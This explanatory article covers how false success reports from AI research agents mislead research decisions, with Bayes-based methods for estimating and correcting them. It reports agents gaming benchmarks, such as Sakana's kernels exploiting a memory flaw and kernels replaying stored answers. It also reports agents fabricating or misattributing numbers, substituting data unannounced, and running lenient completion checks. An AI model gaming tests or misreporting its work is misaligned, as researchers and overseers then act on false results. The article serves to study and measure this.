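# How false positive results from research agents distort the choice of research direction

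## What a false positive is and which decisions it enters

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports experiments with little or no human help. A false positive occurs when the agent reports that an idea worked when it did not. Most of the damage a false positive can do comes later, when people or other agents base decisions on it. An early, well-documented case from February 2025 involved Sakana AI, a startup in Tokyo.

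### The AI CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, Sakana published a report on a system called the AI CUDA Engineer. CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for programming graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation. A CUDA kernel is a small program that performs one operation on these chips, such as multiplying two matrices. Fast kernels are valuable, and few people can write them. Sakana's system used language models to rewrite operations written in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, as kernels. It then searched for faster versions by comparing each candidate's output with PyTorch's, timing the candidates that passed, and showing the best ones to the language models as examples for the next batch.

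*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 186 of 250 test operations, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those. Sakana publicized much larger speedups of 10 to 100 times on common operations, and the project page listed two results of up to 381 and 147 times.

Then a Twitter user posting as @main_horse tested some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited its own test. In a number of cases, a memory flaw in the evaluation code had "allowed [the system] to avoid checking for correctness", according to a company statement quoted in Halfacree (2025), *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. By February 24 Sakana had apologised and said that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark tasks too. Before publication, the company had caught kernels that reused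 the results of an earlier PyTorch run and had discarded those kernels' results, but it had missed the memory exploit.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to the benchmark that Sakana used, explains how a flaw of this type can work. PyTorch's version of the operation leaves the right answer in memory. A kernel that does nothing then gets the same memory for its output, so the test reads the old answer there and the kernel passes, with a very fast time because it did no work.

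Some of the gain was real. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025) reported that a revised system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the benchmark's tasks, which fell to 1.49 after excluding tasks with loopholes. An outside group tested the original kernels for *EvoEngineer* (2025). On the simplest tasks, Sakana had reported 63 kernels that matched or beat PyTorch, but the outside group counted 22. The median kernel ran at 0.82 times PyTorch's speed, compared with the 1.13 Sakana had reported. The two groups used different test scripts, so the comparison is rough. When the outside group rebuilt the system with the loophole closed, it produced 49 faster kernels and a median speedup of 1.10 times, a gain roughly a hundredth of the advertised size.

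In its amended report, Sakana says the exploit occurred in "a small percentage of cases". Those cases could still distort the headline result, because it came from the top of a ranking by speed, where kernels that skip their work tend to end up.

### What counts as a false positive

Whether a result is a false positive depends on what counts as success, as the Sakana case shows. If success means computing the right answer faster than PyTorch, a kernel that does nothing is a false positive, but the system as a whole still succeeds, though with an inflated score. If success means being ten times faster on common operations, the system itself is a false positive. Anyone choosing what to pursue next should therefore define success before reading the report, as the smallest gain that would justify the next step.

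An unverified success is also different from a false one. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none of these successes was verified. Some of them may have been real. Readers of such claims therefore need to estimate how likely a reported success is to be false.

The opposite error is a false negative, a report that an idea failed when it works. False negatives are rarely discovered, because nobody builds on an idea that was reported to fail. A team that demands stronger proof of every success will usually produce more of them.

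The prior is the probability that an idea works, judged before the experiment. Sometimes a physical limit determines it. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and NVIDIA's H100 chip peaks at about 990 trillion a second in 16-bit format, so no kernel that does the full computation on that chip can finish in under 0.138 milliseconds. As the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab points out, a faster time means that something is wrong. Most research ideas have no such limit, so the prior has to rest on how similar ideas have fared. A direction is a line of research that gets the next block of time, compute and attention, such as letting language models write our kernels, as opposed to a single kernel.

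Before research agents, software already searched for improvements using methods known as AutoML. Fortune (2026) describes these methods as relying on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to decide what to try, whereas an agent can read papers and form hypotheses. Some agents do everything from forming a hypothesis to writing the paper. An AutoML system returns a setting and a score, while an agent may return a score, an explanation of it and a claim about where else the finding should hold, each of which can be wrong separately.

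### Where false positives come from

Agents sometimes invent numbers outright, though *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) calls this rare. The paper describes an agent that was pooling the results of earlier studies and found that one source had its numbers in images the agent could not read. The agent made up average weight gains from assumed baselines, ran the standard statistics on them, and reported a "significantly negative" effect with a p-value of 0.047. Some of its other inputs were genuine, and it labelled the step a "reconstruction".

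A bug can also produce a false positive without anyone inventing a result, and the bug may be in the test. One task in the first version of KernelBench averaged everything to a single number and then applied softmax, a function that converts numbers into shares of a total. A single number's share is always one, so a kernel that ignored its input and returned ones would have passed with a very short runtime.

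If test data leaks, a benchmark measures memory instead of skill, because the system has already seen the answers, perhaps in the web text used to train the underlying model. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, considered this almost inevitable with existing datasets, so they tested two agent systems on a new puzzle made of coloured shapes. Neither system looked at the test data, but both sometimes substituted data they had generated, or a subset of the data they had received, without saying so in the papers they wrote. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in agent-written papers, cites work in which other agents did leak held-out data when they had the opportunity.

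Sakana's case is an example of a gamed metric, where a system raises its score in a way its designers did not intend. NIST, the US standards institute, discusses this under its usual name, reward hacking. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, some kernels stored the correct answer during the correctness check and replayed it during the timed run. The benchmark's filters rejected 14.5% of all submissions for this and similar tricks. Better models have not eliminated the problem. A year and a half after Sakana's apology, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reported early runs with apparent speedups above 1,000 times, so the team added explicit rules against such shortcuts to every agent's instructions.

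Chance can produce a false positive even when the experiment has no flaw. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for a few minutes, and keeps the edit if the model's error falls. A commenter on simonpure's Hacker News thread noticed that the last "kept improvement" in the published chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed only sets the starting point for the random numbers used in training, so a lower error with a different seed is luck, and there is no reason to expect it to carry over to the next model. This is a clear example of a false positive, though a forum comment is weak evidence about the project as a whole.

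The last kind of false positive is a conclusion broader than its data. Lange and colleagues found that, for some simple operations, kernels tuned for one input size lost their advantage at other sizes, so "this kernel is faster" was true only of the size tested. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and less depression and the other to find none, using only defensible methods. The first agent reported that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in the blood went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855). On the same scale, however, the second agent's 95% interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher. This includes the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis could not rule out the effect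 it said was absent. One of the two conclusions may be right, but neither follows from the survey alone.

How dishonest these causes look doesn't affect how much a team loses by acting on a false result. A kernel's measured time will be too short whether the agent deliberately moves work to where the timer doesn't measure it or mistakenly puts a synchronization command on the wrong line. A team that adopts the kernel loses the same number of months in both cases.

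Honest agents would still produce false positives. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), two agents refused a supervisor's request to change a recorded accuracy from 0.710 to 0.85. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that a review of its agents' code and model calls found no misrepresentation. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. These findings are encouraging about how often false positives will occur, but honesty does not prevent those caused by lucky seeds or by tests whose answer is always one. Intent does matter when choosing a check, because a system that searches for holes in the test will go on to search for holes in the check, while an ordinary bug will not.

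### A result as an input to a decision

The link between a result and a decision is unusually easy to see in Autoresearch, because the decision rule is part of the program. VentureBeat reports that the agent keeps a change if the error falls and otherwise reverts it and tries again, and that one overnight run completed 126 experiments. Each kept change becomes part of the script used in later experiments, so a change kept because of a false positive at experiment 10 can still be in the script at experiment 126.

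The AI CUDA Engineer reused its results on a larger scale. It gave the language models the fastest kernels that had passed the test as examples, and it archived successful kernels for use in new tasks. A kernel that passed by skipping the required computation could therefore become an example for later ones. Sakana then released about 30,000 kernels, more than 17,000 of them labelled as verified, and suggested that other developers train models on them.

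Human decisions follow the same pattern with less discipline. A laboratory reads that a method worked and moves two people and a month of computing time onto it. Outsiders adjust their expectations too. *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covered the system under the tag "recursive self improvement via evolution". Clark described the bogus kernels but still predicted that at least one AI-optimized kernel would be widely used by the end of the year and that AI development would speed up as a result. That forecast may have been reasonable on other grounds, but it also shows how a result keeps shaping expectations after part of it has proved false.

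A false result causes harm in three ways. The most direct is follow-up work, which includes experiments that make sense only if the earlier result is true, such as tuning the method, scaling it up or combining it with something else. Some of this work falls on people who never believed the claim. In March 2026, a year after the correction, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's archive as a point of comparison because no other public archive of that size had suitable results. For each of 59 problems, the researchers had to review the fastest supposedly correct kernel for gaming and, if it failed, reject it and review the next fastest.

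The loss from abandoned alternatives is harder to see. A laboratory that spends its next quarter on the apparent winner can't spend it on the runner-up, which may have been the better idea. Missed discoveries aren't recorded, so this loss tends to be missing from any later accounting.

The time to discovery is the time between acting on a false positive and learning that it is false. The longer it is, the longer follow-up work continues and alternatives go unexplored. Sakana's error surfaced within days because the kernels were public and anyone with the right chip could run them. Had the company kept them in-house and built a product on them, the first sign of trouble might have been a product that was slow for no apparent reason.

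A false result that nobody acts on wastes only what it took to produce. Lange and colleagues estimated that each kernel took $15 in model fees and under two hours of running time, so that is the whole loss if a false kernel result goes unread. The loss is just as limited if a false result reaches a decision without changing it, for instance because the laboratory had already committed to the direction and would have spent the month on it anyway. The harm therefore depends on which choice the result changed and how much was at stake in that choice, and cannot be determined from the experiment alone.

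Someone with a report of success and a budget to allocate can estimate four things in order. The first is the chance that the report is false, because all the later estimates are weighted by it. The second is the size of the overstatement, because reporting a real gain of 1.1 times as 100 times can distort a budget as badly as reporting a gain where there is none. The third is the loss from acting on the report if it is wrong, including the alternatives given up and the time until someone notices. The last is the value of a check, which depends on the other three. A check is worth running only if its result could change what happens next.

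## Estimating how likely a reported success is to be false

Suppose a laboratory gives a research agent 100 ideas to test, of which 20 work and 80 do not. The agent reports success on 90% of the ideas that work, which makes 18 true reports, and on 5% of the ideas that don't, which makes 4 false ones. So 18 of the 22 reported successes, or 82%, are true. If the agent instead reports success on 30% of the ideas that don't work, it makes 24 false reports, and only 18 of the 42 reported successes, or 43%, are true.

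This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It needs three inputs: the prior (20% here), the detection rate, which is the share of working ideas that the agent reports as working (90%), and the false positive rate, which is the share of non-working ideas that the agent also reports as working (5% or 30%). Then:

share of reported successes that are true = (prior × detection rate) / (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false positive rate)

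The probability that a reported success is true is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f), where p is the prior probability that the idea works, d is the detection rate (how often the agent reports success when the idea works) and f is the false positive rate (how often it reports success when the idea doesn't work). The probability that the reported success is false is 1 minus this value.

Someone deciding whether to build on a report needs to know what share of reported successes are false. That share depends on the prior as well as the false positive rate. In the example, 18% of reported successes are false when the false positive rate is 5%, and 57% are false when it is 30%.

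*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) gives a version simple enough for mental arithmetic. The odds that a reported success is real are the prior odds multiplied by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. A prior of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. With rates of 90% and 5%, the multiplier is 18, so the odds become 18 to 4, which is 82% again. With rates of 90% and 30%, the multiplier is 3, so the odds become 3 to 4, or 43%. Statisticians call the multiplier a likelihood ratio, and it measures how strong a reported success is as evidence. An agent that reports success whatever happens has a detection rate and a false positive rate of 100%, so its multiplier is 1 and its reports do not change the odds.

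Once an agent finds most of the ideas that work, finding the rest makes its reported successes only slightly more reliable. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase the share of reported successes that are real from 82% to 83%, while halving the false positive rate to 2.5% would increase it to 90%.

The prior matters even more. This table keeps the detection rate at 90% and shows the share of reported successes that are true:

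| Prior | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 20% | 82% | 43% |
| 5% | 49% | 14% |
| 1% | 15% | 3% |

Reported successes are most likely to be false when the idea is ambitious, because few ambitious ideas work. An agent's report that a small change to a training script helped a little may be believable at once. The same agent's report of a new training method that halves costs probably isn't, although it is more likely to make a laboratory change direction. That report is still informative, since raising the probability that the method works from 1% to 15% is a large change. An idea with a 15% chance of halving costs may well justify another experiment, but not the budget of an established result.

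### Ioannidis and the effect of bias

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) is the best-known use of this formula outside medical testing. It takes the ratio of true to false hypotheses in a field as the prior odds. In one example, a study tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, and perhaps ten of them have one. If the study has a 60% chance of detecting each real link and uses the usual 5% threshold, a variant that just crosses the threshold has about a 0.12% chance of being linked to schizophrenia. That is twelve times the prior, but the reported link is still almost certainly false. By contrast, a positive result from a well-run, adequately large clinical trial is true about 85% of the time if the treatment had a 50% prior chance of working.

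Ioannidis expected the share of true findings to fall as a field tests more hypotheses and selects them less carefully. Research agents make both more likely, because when a test costs a few dollars, a laboratory can afford to try ideas that no one would have spent a week on. The average prior probability that a tested hypothesis is true then falls.

The essay also models bias, meaning everything other than luck that turns a negative result into a reported finding. Bias converts a share u of would-be negative results in this way. If luck alone gives a false positive rate of 5%, the total rate is 5% plus u times the remaining 95%, so a u of about 26% raises it to 30%. An agent's report that p < 0.05 therefore accounts only for luck, and bugs, leaked data and gamed metrics add to the false positive rate.

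Bias also limits what a bigger experiment can achieve, because repeating a broken test reproduces its error. With a prior of 20% and a u of 25%, half the reported successes are false even if the experiment runs enough seeds to eliminate luck and detect every idea that works.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, objected that the essay's "proof" was partly circular. They argued that its model weakens the evidence from every study so much that none can give a claim more than modest support, which guarantees a pessimistic conclusion. Ioannidis (2007), in the *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the equations accept any significance threshold and that the probability of a finding being true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in the examples. Both sides accepted Bayes' theorem but disagreed about which numbers to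 put into it, and nobody could measure u directly for published medicine. A laboratory can measure u for a research agent by running the agent on problems whose answers the laboratory knows.

*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains another limitation that also applies to agents, which is that the model treats each hypothesis as either true or false, like a disease that a patient has or doesn't have. Real improvements vary in size. Fixing the smallest worthwhile gain in advance gives "works" a definite meaning, but an idea that falls just short of that threshold will produce a false positive much more easily than an idea that does nothing. An agent's false positive rate therefore depends on how close its failed ideas come to the threshold.

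### What audits of research agents have found

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of sciences of any recent audit. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, in fields from plasma physics to quantum computing. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, with no time limit. They received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of the conditions their own paper had to meet. An automated grader then compared each of the 135 resulting papers with its code and logs.

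The grader failed 114 of the papers on integrity. Ninety did not match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not done. Many had several of these faults. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6, Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, and the other six agents on none.

Some failures came from careless checking. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of runs, left four of them out of the launch script, and then based its completion check on that script, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. Lee and colleagues read the full records of 64 attempts and found lenient checking of this general sort in 58.

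*Beyond fabrication* used the same set of papers to study reported numbers that contradict the evidence. Human annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and 6 appeared nowhere. After weighting to represent all the numbers in the papers, misattributed results made up 81% of the unsupported ones. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its own method, but that score came from a baseline run. Other papers gave a standard deviation as a mean, or a single seed's result as an average over several. A simple search of the agent's files for the reported numbers accepted 87–95% of the unsupported claims, because misattributed numbers do appear there.

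A second grader, Claude Opus 5.5, also graded 30 of the papers and passed 12 of them, while the original grader, GPT-6-Astra, had passed 6 of the same 30. Both graders ranked the groups of agents in the same order, so the comparison between groups seems more reliable than the figure of 114.

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) examined the whole research process as well as the final paper. They ran six combinations of model and software on 50 tasks, then used two language models to search the 300 records for 14 types of integrity violation, from invented citations to tuning on test data. The search found 3,964 violations, an average of 13.2 per run, and only one run had none. Open-ended research projects averaged 17.6, and tasks with a fixed score to optimize averaged 6 to 7. Misreported results and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of the total. On 60 other runs annotated by experts,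 87% of the search's findings were correct and it found 83% of the violations, so the average is probably about right.

Lee and colleagues report that MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine learning research, found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks.

Controlled experiments can show how a false success arises. Luo and colleagues set a known maximum score for their coloured-shapes puzzle by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect solver would score about 80% or 70%. Of the two systems they tested, The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with other data. Agent Laboratory exceeded the maximum once, by one percentage point. A reader who knew the maximum could reject these scores immediately, but in real research the maximum is usually unknown.

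In another experiment, they took five finished candidates from each project and reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 then picked that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Both systems used test scores to decide what to report, which inflates the reported score even when every number is genuine.

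Luo and colleagues also tested how well a language model could detect methodological flaws from the paper alone. It flagged 47% of projects that had a given flaw and 44% of projects that did not. The likelihood ratio was about 1.1, so its judgment was almost worthless as evidence. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78% and 30% respectively, a ratio of 2.6.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have LLM agents turn a machine learning idea into a paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The models "consistently reported success despite clear failures", and in one case they went on to test a hypothesis although the baseline was performing 95% below established benchmarks. In another case, the agent hit a time limit and replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one, so a positive result would have been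 evidence for a different idea. The fourth attempt became a conference paper, whose main result was that a plausible way of detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training did not work well.

### Why these figures are not false positive rates

The false positive rate, f, is the share of non-working ideas that an agent reports as working. The 84% figure (114 out of 135) is the share of papers with at least one integrity defect, which can be very different from f. Using 84% as f in the formula, with a prior of 20% and a detection rate of 90%, would make only 21% of reported successes true.

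Many defects do not invalidate the main claim. *Beyond fabrication* describes one paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine. Neither error is likely to make a failed idea look successful, but reporting the baseline's score as the new method's could. An integrity check counts all three as defects.

Some papers did not claim success. About half the directions in *Into the Unknown* were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise an algorithm can tolerate. In another *Into the Unknown* project, GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that its method had missed the target and made the shortfall the focus of its paper. The scientist didn't get the working method they wanted, but the result isn't a false positive.

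Integrity checks also miss false positives. A paper can describe its code accurately and have a log for every number, yet report a result that came from one lucky seed. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that agents' studies often use a single seed or make comparisons without estimating variance. The false positive rate could therefore be higher or lower than the defect rate.

A false positive rate is also hard to calculate because its denominator is the number of ideas that don't work, which nobody knows for unpublished research directions. Trehan and Chopra observed three failures but did not count how many the agents had declared successful. Even if the agents had declared all three successful, such a small sample would be compatible with a rate anywhere from 29% to 100%.

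The figures depend on the set-up. Siow and colleagues deliberately left test files where the agents could open them, and stated computing limits but did not enforce them, to see whether agents would respect the rules. A laboratory that locks its test files away should see fewer violations. The average over nine agents is also a poor guide to any one of them, because their pass rates range from zero to 11 in 15.

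These audits are still useful for comparing agents and interpreting individual reports. If nobody can trace a report's main number to the experiment it supposedly came from, it is sensible to give the report a likelihood ratio near 1 and return to the prior. Concluding that the idea failed would be a mistake, because in *Beyond fabrication*, annotators later found proper support for most of the numbers that the paper's automatic tracer could not confirm.

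### Agents tested on data with nothing to find

Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, measured a false positive rate. Each agent received a data set with 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might help to predict them. It could try various models before saying whether its forecast would beat a simple benchmark, the average of past returns. In 110 of the data sets, none of the series had any predictive value, so every claim of success was a false positive. In 80 others, one series explained 1% of the variation in returns, which is a weak but real signal. For comparison, Liu ran a standard statistical test that corrects for examining several predictors.

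The last column of this table applies the formula to Liu's results with a prior of 20%:

| | Success reported, no signal | Success reported, weak signal | Share of reported successes that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 35% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 47% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 24% |
| Standard test | 8% | 56% | 64% |

Terra found the most real signals, but its reported successes are less trustworthy than Sol's because it also reported success far more often when there was no signal. When Liu made the standard test as permissive as the agents, none of the three commercial agents was clearly better than the test at detecting the signal, and Qwen was worse.

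The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The data contained at most one simple relationship, of exactly the kind the standard test looks for, and the data sets with no relationship happened to include more misleading series than usual. The task is also narrow, so the rates are of little use for estimating how often an agent would wrongly report that a new training method works.

Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the three commercial agents to claim success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried. False positive rates fell to 3% for Opus, 1% for Terra and zero for Sol. Detection of real signals also fell, to 45% for Opus, 15% for Terra and 6% for Sol. The change looks worthwhile for Opus, since the share of its reported successes that are true would rise from 35% to about 79%.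 Sol, however, would miss nearly every real signal of this size.

The wording of a request also affects how often agents claim success. In a related experiment, Liu told the agents either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that success was very unlikely. Opus claimed success in 61% of cases after the optimistic sentence and 32% after the sceptical one, Sol in 59% and 19%, and Terra in 87% and 34%. The optimistic sentence also increased false positives on data with no signal. Some of the agents' models had exploited repeated patterns in this simulated data, but Liu tested the worst case for Terra and a large difference remained.

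A manager who thinks an idea is promising may say so in the instructions, which makes the agent more likely to report success. If the manager then enters the same high prior into the formula when judging the report, the optimism counts twice. It is safer to write the prior down and keep it out of the prompt.

The agents were overconfident in the successes they reported. When the commercial agents claimed success, they gave their models an average chance of 59–69% of beating the benchmark on later data, and the models did so 35–48% of the time. Qwen gave its models an average chance of 54%, and they beat the benchmark 8% of the time. Once Liu knew whether an agent had claimed success, the agent's stated probability added almost nothing to the prediction of whether its model would beat the benchmark.

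### Measuring the rate by planting failures

A laboratory can get a first estimate from its existing records. Suppose it believes that 20% of its ideas work, and its agent reports success on 42% of them. If the agent detects 90% of the ideas that work, true successes account for 18 of those 42 percentage points. The other 24 must come from the 80% of ideas that don't work, which gives a false positive rate of 30%. The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumed prior and detection rate, but the calculation takes a minute and can show that something is badly wrong.

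A better method, which copies Liu's design, is to give the agent ideas that are known not to work and count how often it reports that they do. The laboratory can create such tests by removing the signal from a dataset, for example by shuffling the labels, or by using a change that cannot matter, such as the new random seed that the autoresearch agent kept as an improvement. The correct answer is certain in both cases, but a capable agent may notice that they are odd. The laboratory's own unpublished failures look more like real work, and they expose the agent to the real evaluation code, including any bugs.

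Some of the old failures planted to measure an agent's false positive rate may be good ideas that the laboratory tested badly. If a tenth of them actually work and the agent detects 90% of those, an agent with a true false positive rate of 5% would appear to have one of 13.5%. The laboratory should plant only ideas that it tested thoroughly, and should look again at any that the agent reports as a success, since the idea may work after all.

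The planted ideas should be presented in the same form as real ones, with the same instructions, budget and enthusiasm. Someone should also decide beforehand what counts as a reported success, and a person who doesn't know which ideas are planted should read the reports. Otherwise, a false success is easy to excuse afterwards because the agent mentioned a limitation late in its report.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many failures are planted. If the agent reports success on none of 30 planted failures, its false positive rate could still be close to 10%. If it reports success on 5 of 50, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 21%. With a prior of 20% and a detection rate of 90%, that interval implies that 51% to 84% of reported successes are true. This range is wide, but it is narrow enough to rule out both trusting every report and discarding every report.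 Running the same idea repeatedly adds less information than planting different ones. In Liu's tests, two runs of the same commercial agent on the same data reached the same verdict at least 80% of the time.

The laboratory also needs the detection rate, because an agent that never reports success would look perfect if the laboratory measured only false positives. It can measure the detection rate by planting ideas that are known to work. Their gains should be about as large as the smallest gain that would justify the next step, since an agent that finds every large effect may still miss small ones.

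A measured rate applies to one agent, one set of instructions and one kind of task. A new model or a rewritten prompt can change it, and a supplier may update a model without changing its name. For this reason, Liu repeated the ordinary runs of Sol and Terra and found false positive rates of 20% and 41%, close to the original 16% and 44%. A laboratory that includes a few planted ideas in every batch would notice if its agent's rate changed.

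## Correcting for having picked the best-looking result

The Bayes calculation applies to one report at a time, but research agents usually try many changes, keep the ones that score better and report the best. Each change they try is another chance to get a false positive by luck.

Suppose an agent tries 20 ideas that do not work, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success. The chance that all 20 look like failures is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one looks like a success is 64%. For 100 such ideas it is over 99%. Similar ideas tend to be lucky or unlucky together, which makes these chances somewhat lower. Someone who reads only about the idea that looked successful will think the risk of a false positive was 5%.

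The reader therefore needs to know how many ideas the agent tried, including the ones it abandoned, in order to set a stricter standard. If each of the 20 ideas must pass a test that only 0.25% of useless ideas pass, the chance of any false success falls back to about 5%. But the agent will miss more of the ideas that work, and the stricter standard doesn't correct the size of the reported gain.

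### The winner's curse

A measured gain is the true gain plus luck. If someone chooses an idea before the test, luck is as likely to lower its score as to raise it, so the measured gain is right on average. But when someone chooses the idea with the best score, luck probably helped it come first, so its measured gain is too high on average, even though each measurement was fair. This effect is called the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) credits the result to earlier work, including a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler, who called it the optimizer's curse.

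The size of the correction depends on how much the ideas really differ and how noisy the test is. Suppose an agent proposes changes to a system that already works. Most changes make it slightly worse, so their true effects average −2 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The test adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 points. Variances add up, so the measured gains have a variance of 9 + 16 = 25, of which 9, or 36%, reflects real differences. If both the effects and the errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate keeps 36% of a change's measured distance from the average:

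expected true gain = average + 0.36 × (measured gain − average)

A measured gain of 8 points is 10 points above the average of −2. Keeping 3.6 of those 10 points gives an expected true gain of −2 + 3.6 = 1.6 points. A measured gain of 3 points gives −2 + 1.8 = −0.2, so such a change does slight harm on average. The break-even point is a measured gain of about 3.6 points. An agent that keeps every change with a positive score is using a threshold of zero, which is right only if the average proposal is harmless.

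Trying more changes still helps, but it also inflates the winner's measured gain. In this example, the best of 4 changes will on average show a gain of about 3 points and have a true effect of about zero. The best of 16 will show a gain of about 7 points and have a true effect of about 1 point, so the overestimate grows from about 3 points to about 6.

The formula already discounts high scores, so it needs no further adjustment for the number of attempts. A laboratory can estimate the realistic average and spread that the formula requires by scoring a batch of its agent's earlier proposals, including rejected ones, on fresh data.

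### Hu and Tang's experiments

To measure the winner's curse in practice, Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model improves its own instructions. The model starts with an instruction as short as "Classify the question." In each round it reads the current instruction (the incumbent) and four examples it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The program scores these on a selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the incumbent. Every round uses the same selection set.

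The main experiments used Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on three tasks. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

The noise in such a comparison comes from the items on which only one of the two instructions gives a right answer. If these make up 10% of the items, the measured gain has a standard error of about 8 points with 16 items and 2 points with 256. All four candidates share part of this error because the program compares them with the same incumbent on the same items. If the incumbent scored high by luck, all four look worse than they are. Hu and Tang's model separates this shared error from each candidate's own error, which was roughly half of the total variance and is the only part of the error that can help a candidate beat the other three.

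In some runs, they also scored every candidate on 600 held-out items not used to choose it. The first rewrite often helped, and on TREC 75–100% of first-round candidates beat the one-sentence original. Later proposals were mostly harmful. Only 4–39% beat the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a stronger model to write the proposals made little difference. A one-sentence instruction leaves a lot to fix, but once the obvious gaps are filled, most further edits probably disturb something that works.

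With 16 selection items, the best candidate's real lead over the average of its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The noise model predicted this percentage with an average error of about 6 percentage points. The shrinking formula therefore seems to describe these loops well, but it needs separate inputs for each task.

Hu and Tang then ran a second study, with its main hypotheses fixed in advance. It used 600 new held-out items and eight runs for each combination of task, model and selection-set size. The examples of errors came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the scoring without giving the model more information. The table shows results for the simple rule of keeping whichever instruction scores better. "Excess" is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy, and all figures are in percentage points.

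| | Held-out gain, 16 items | Excess, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7B model | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. On TREC the instructions did improve, but by less than the selection-set scores indicated. On Banking77 the loop with 16 items produced a complete false positive, since its selection-set score rose by 12.5 points while its held-out accuracy ended slightly below where it started.

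Scoring the larger selection set took 16 times as much computation. It led to better instructions on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference in held-out gains was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most laboratories give their agents a system that already works, and in that setting, picking the best-looking result can account for nearly all of the apparent progress. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from a competent instruction and used 16 selection items, its selection-set scores rose by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. Its held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. When GEPA, a widely used program for optimizing prompts, started from its own best earlier result, its validation scores rose by 25 points on both tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

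All of these experiments used short instructions and models of at most 27 billion parameters. An agent that edits training code has a different mix of good and bad proposals, so the percentages may not apply to it. Random variation between training runs would also add noise, which should make the winner's curse worse if the proposals are otherwise similar.

### Lock-in and stricter rules

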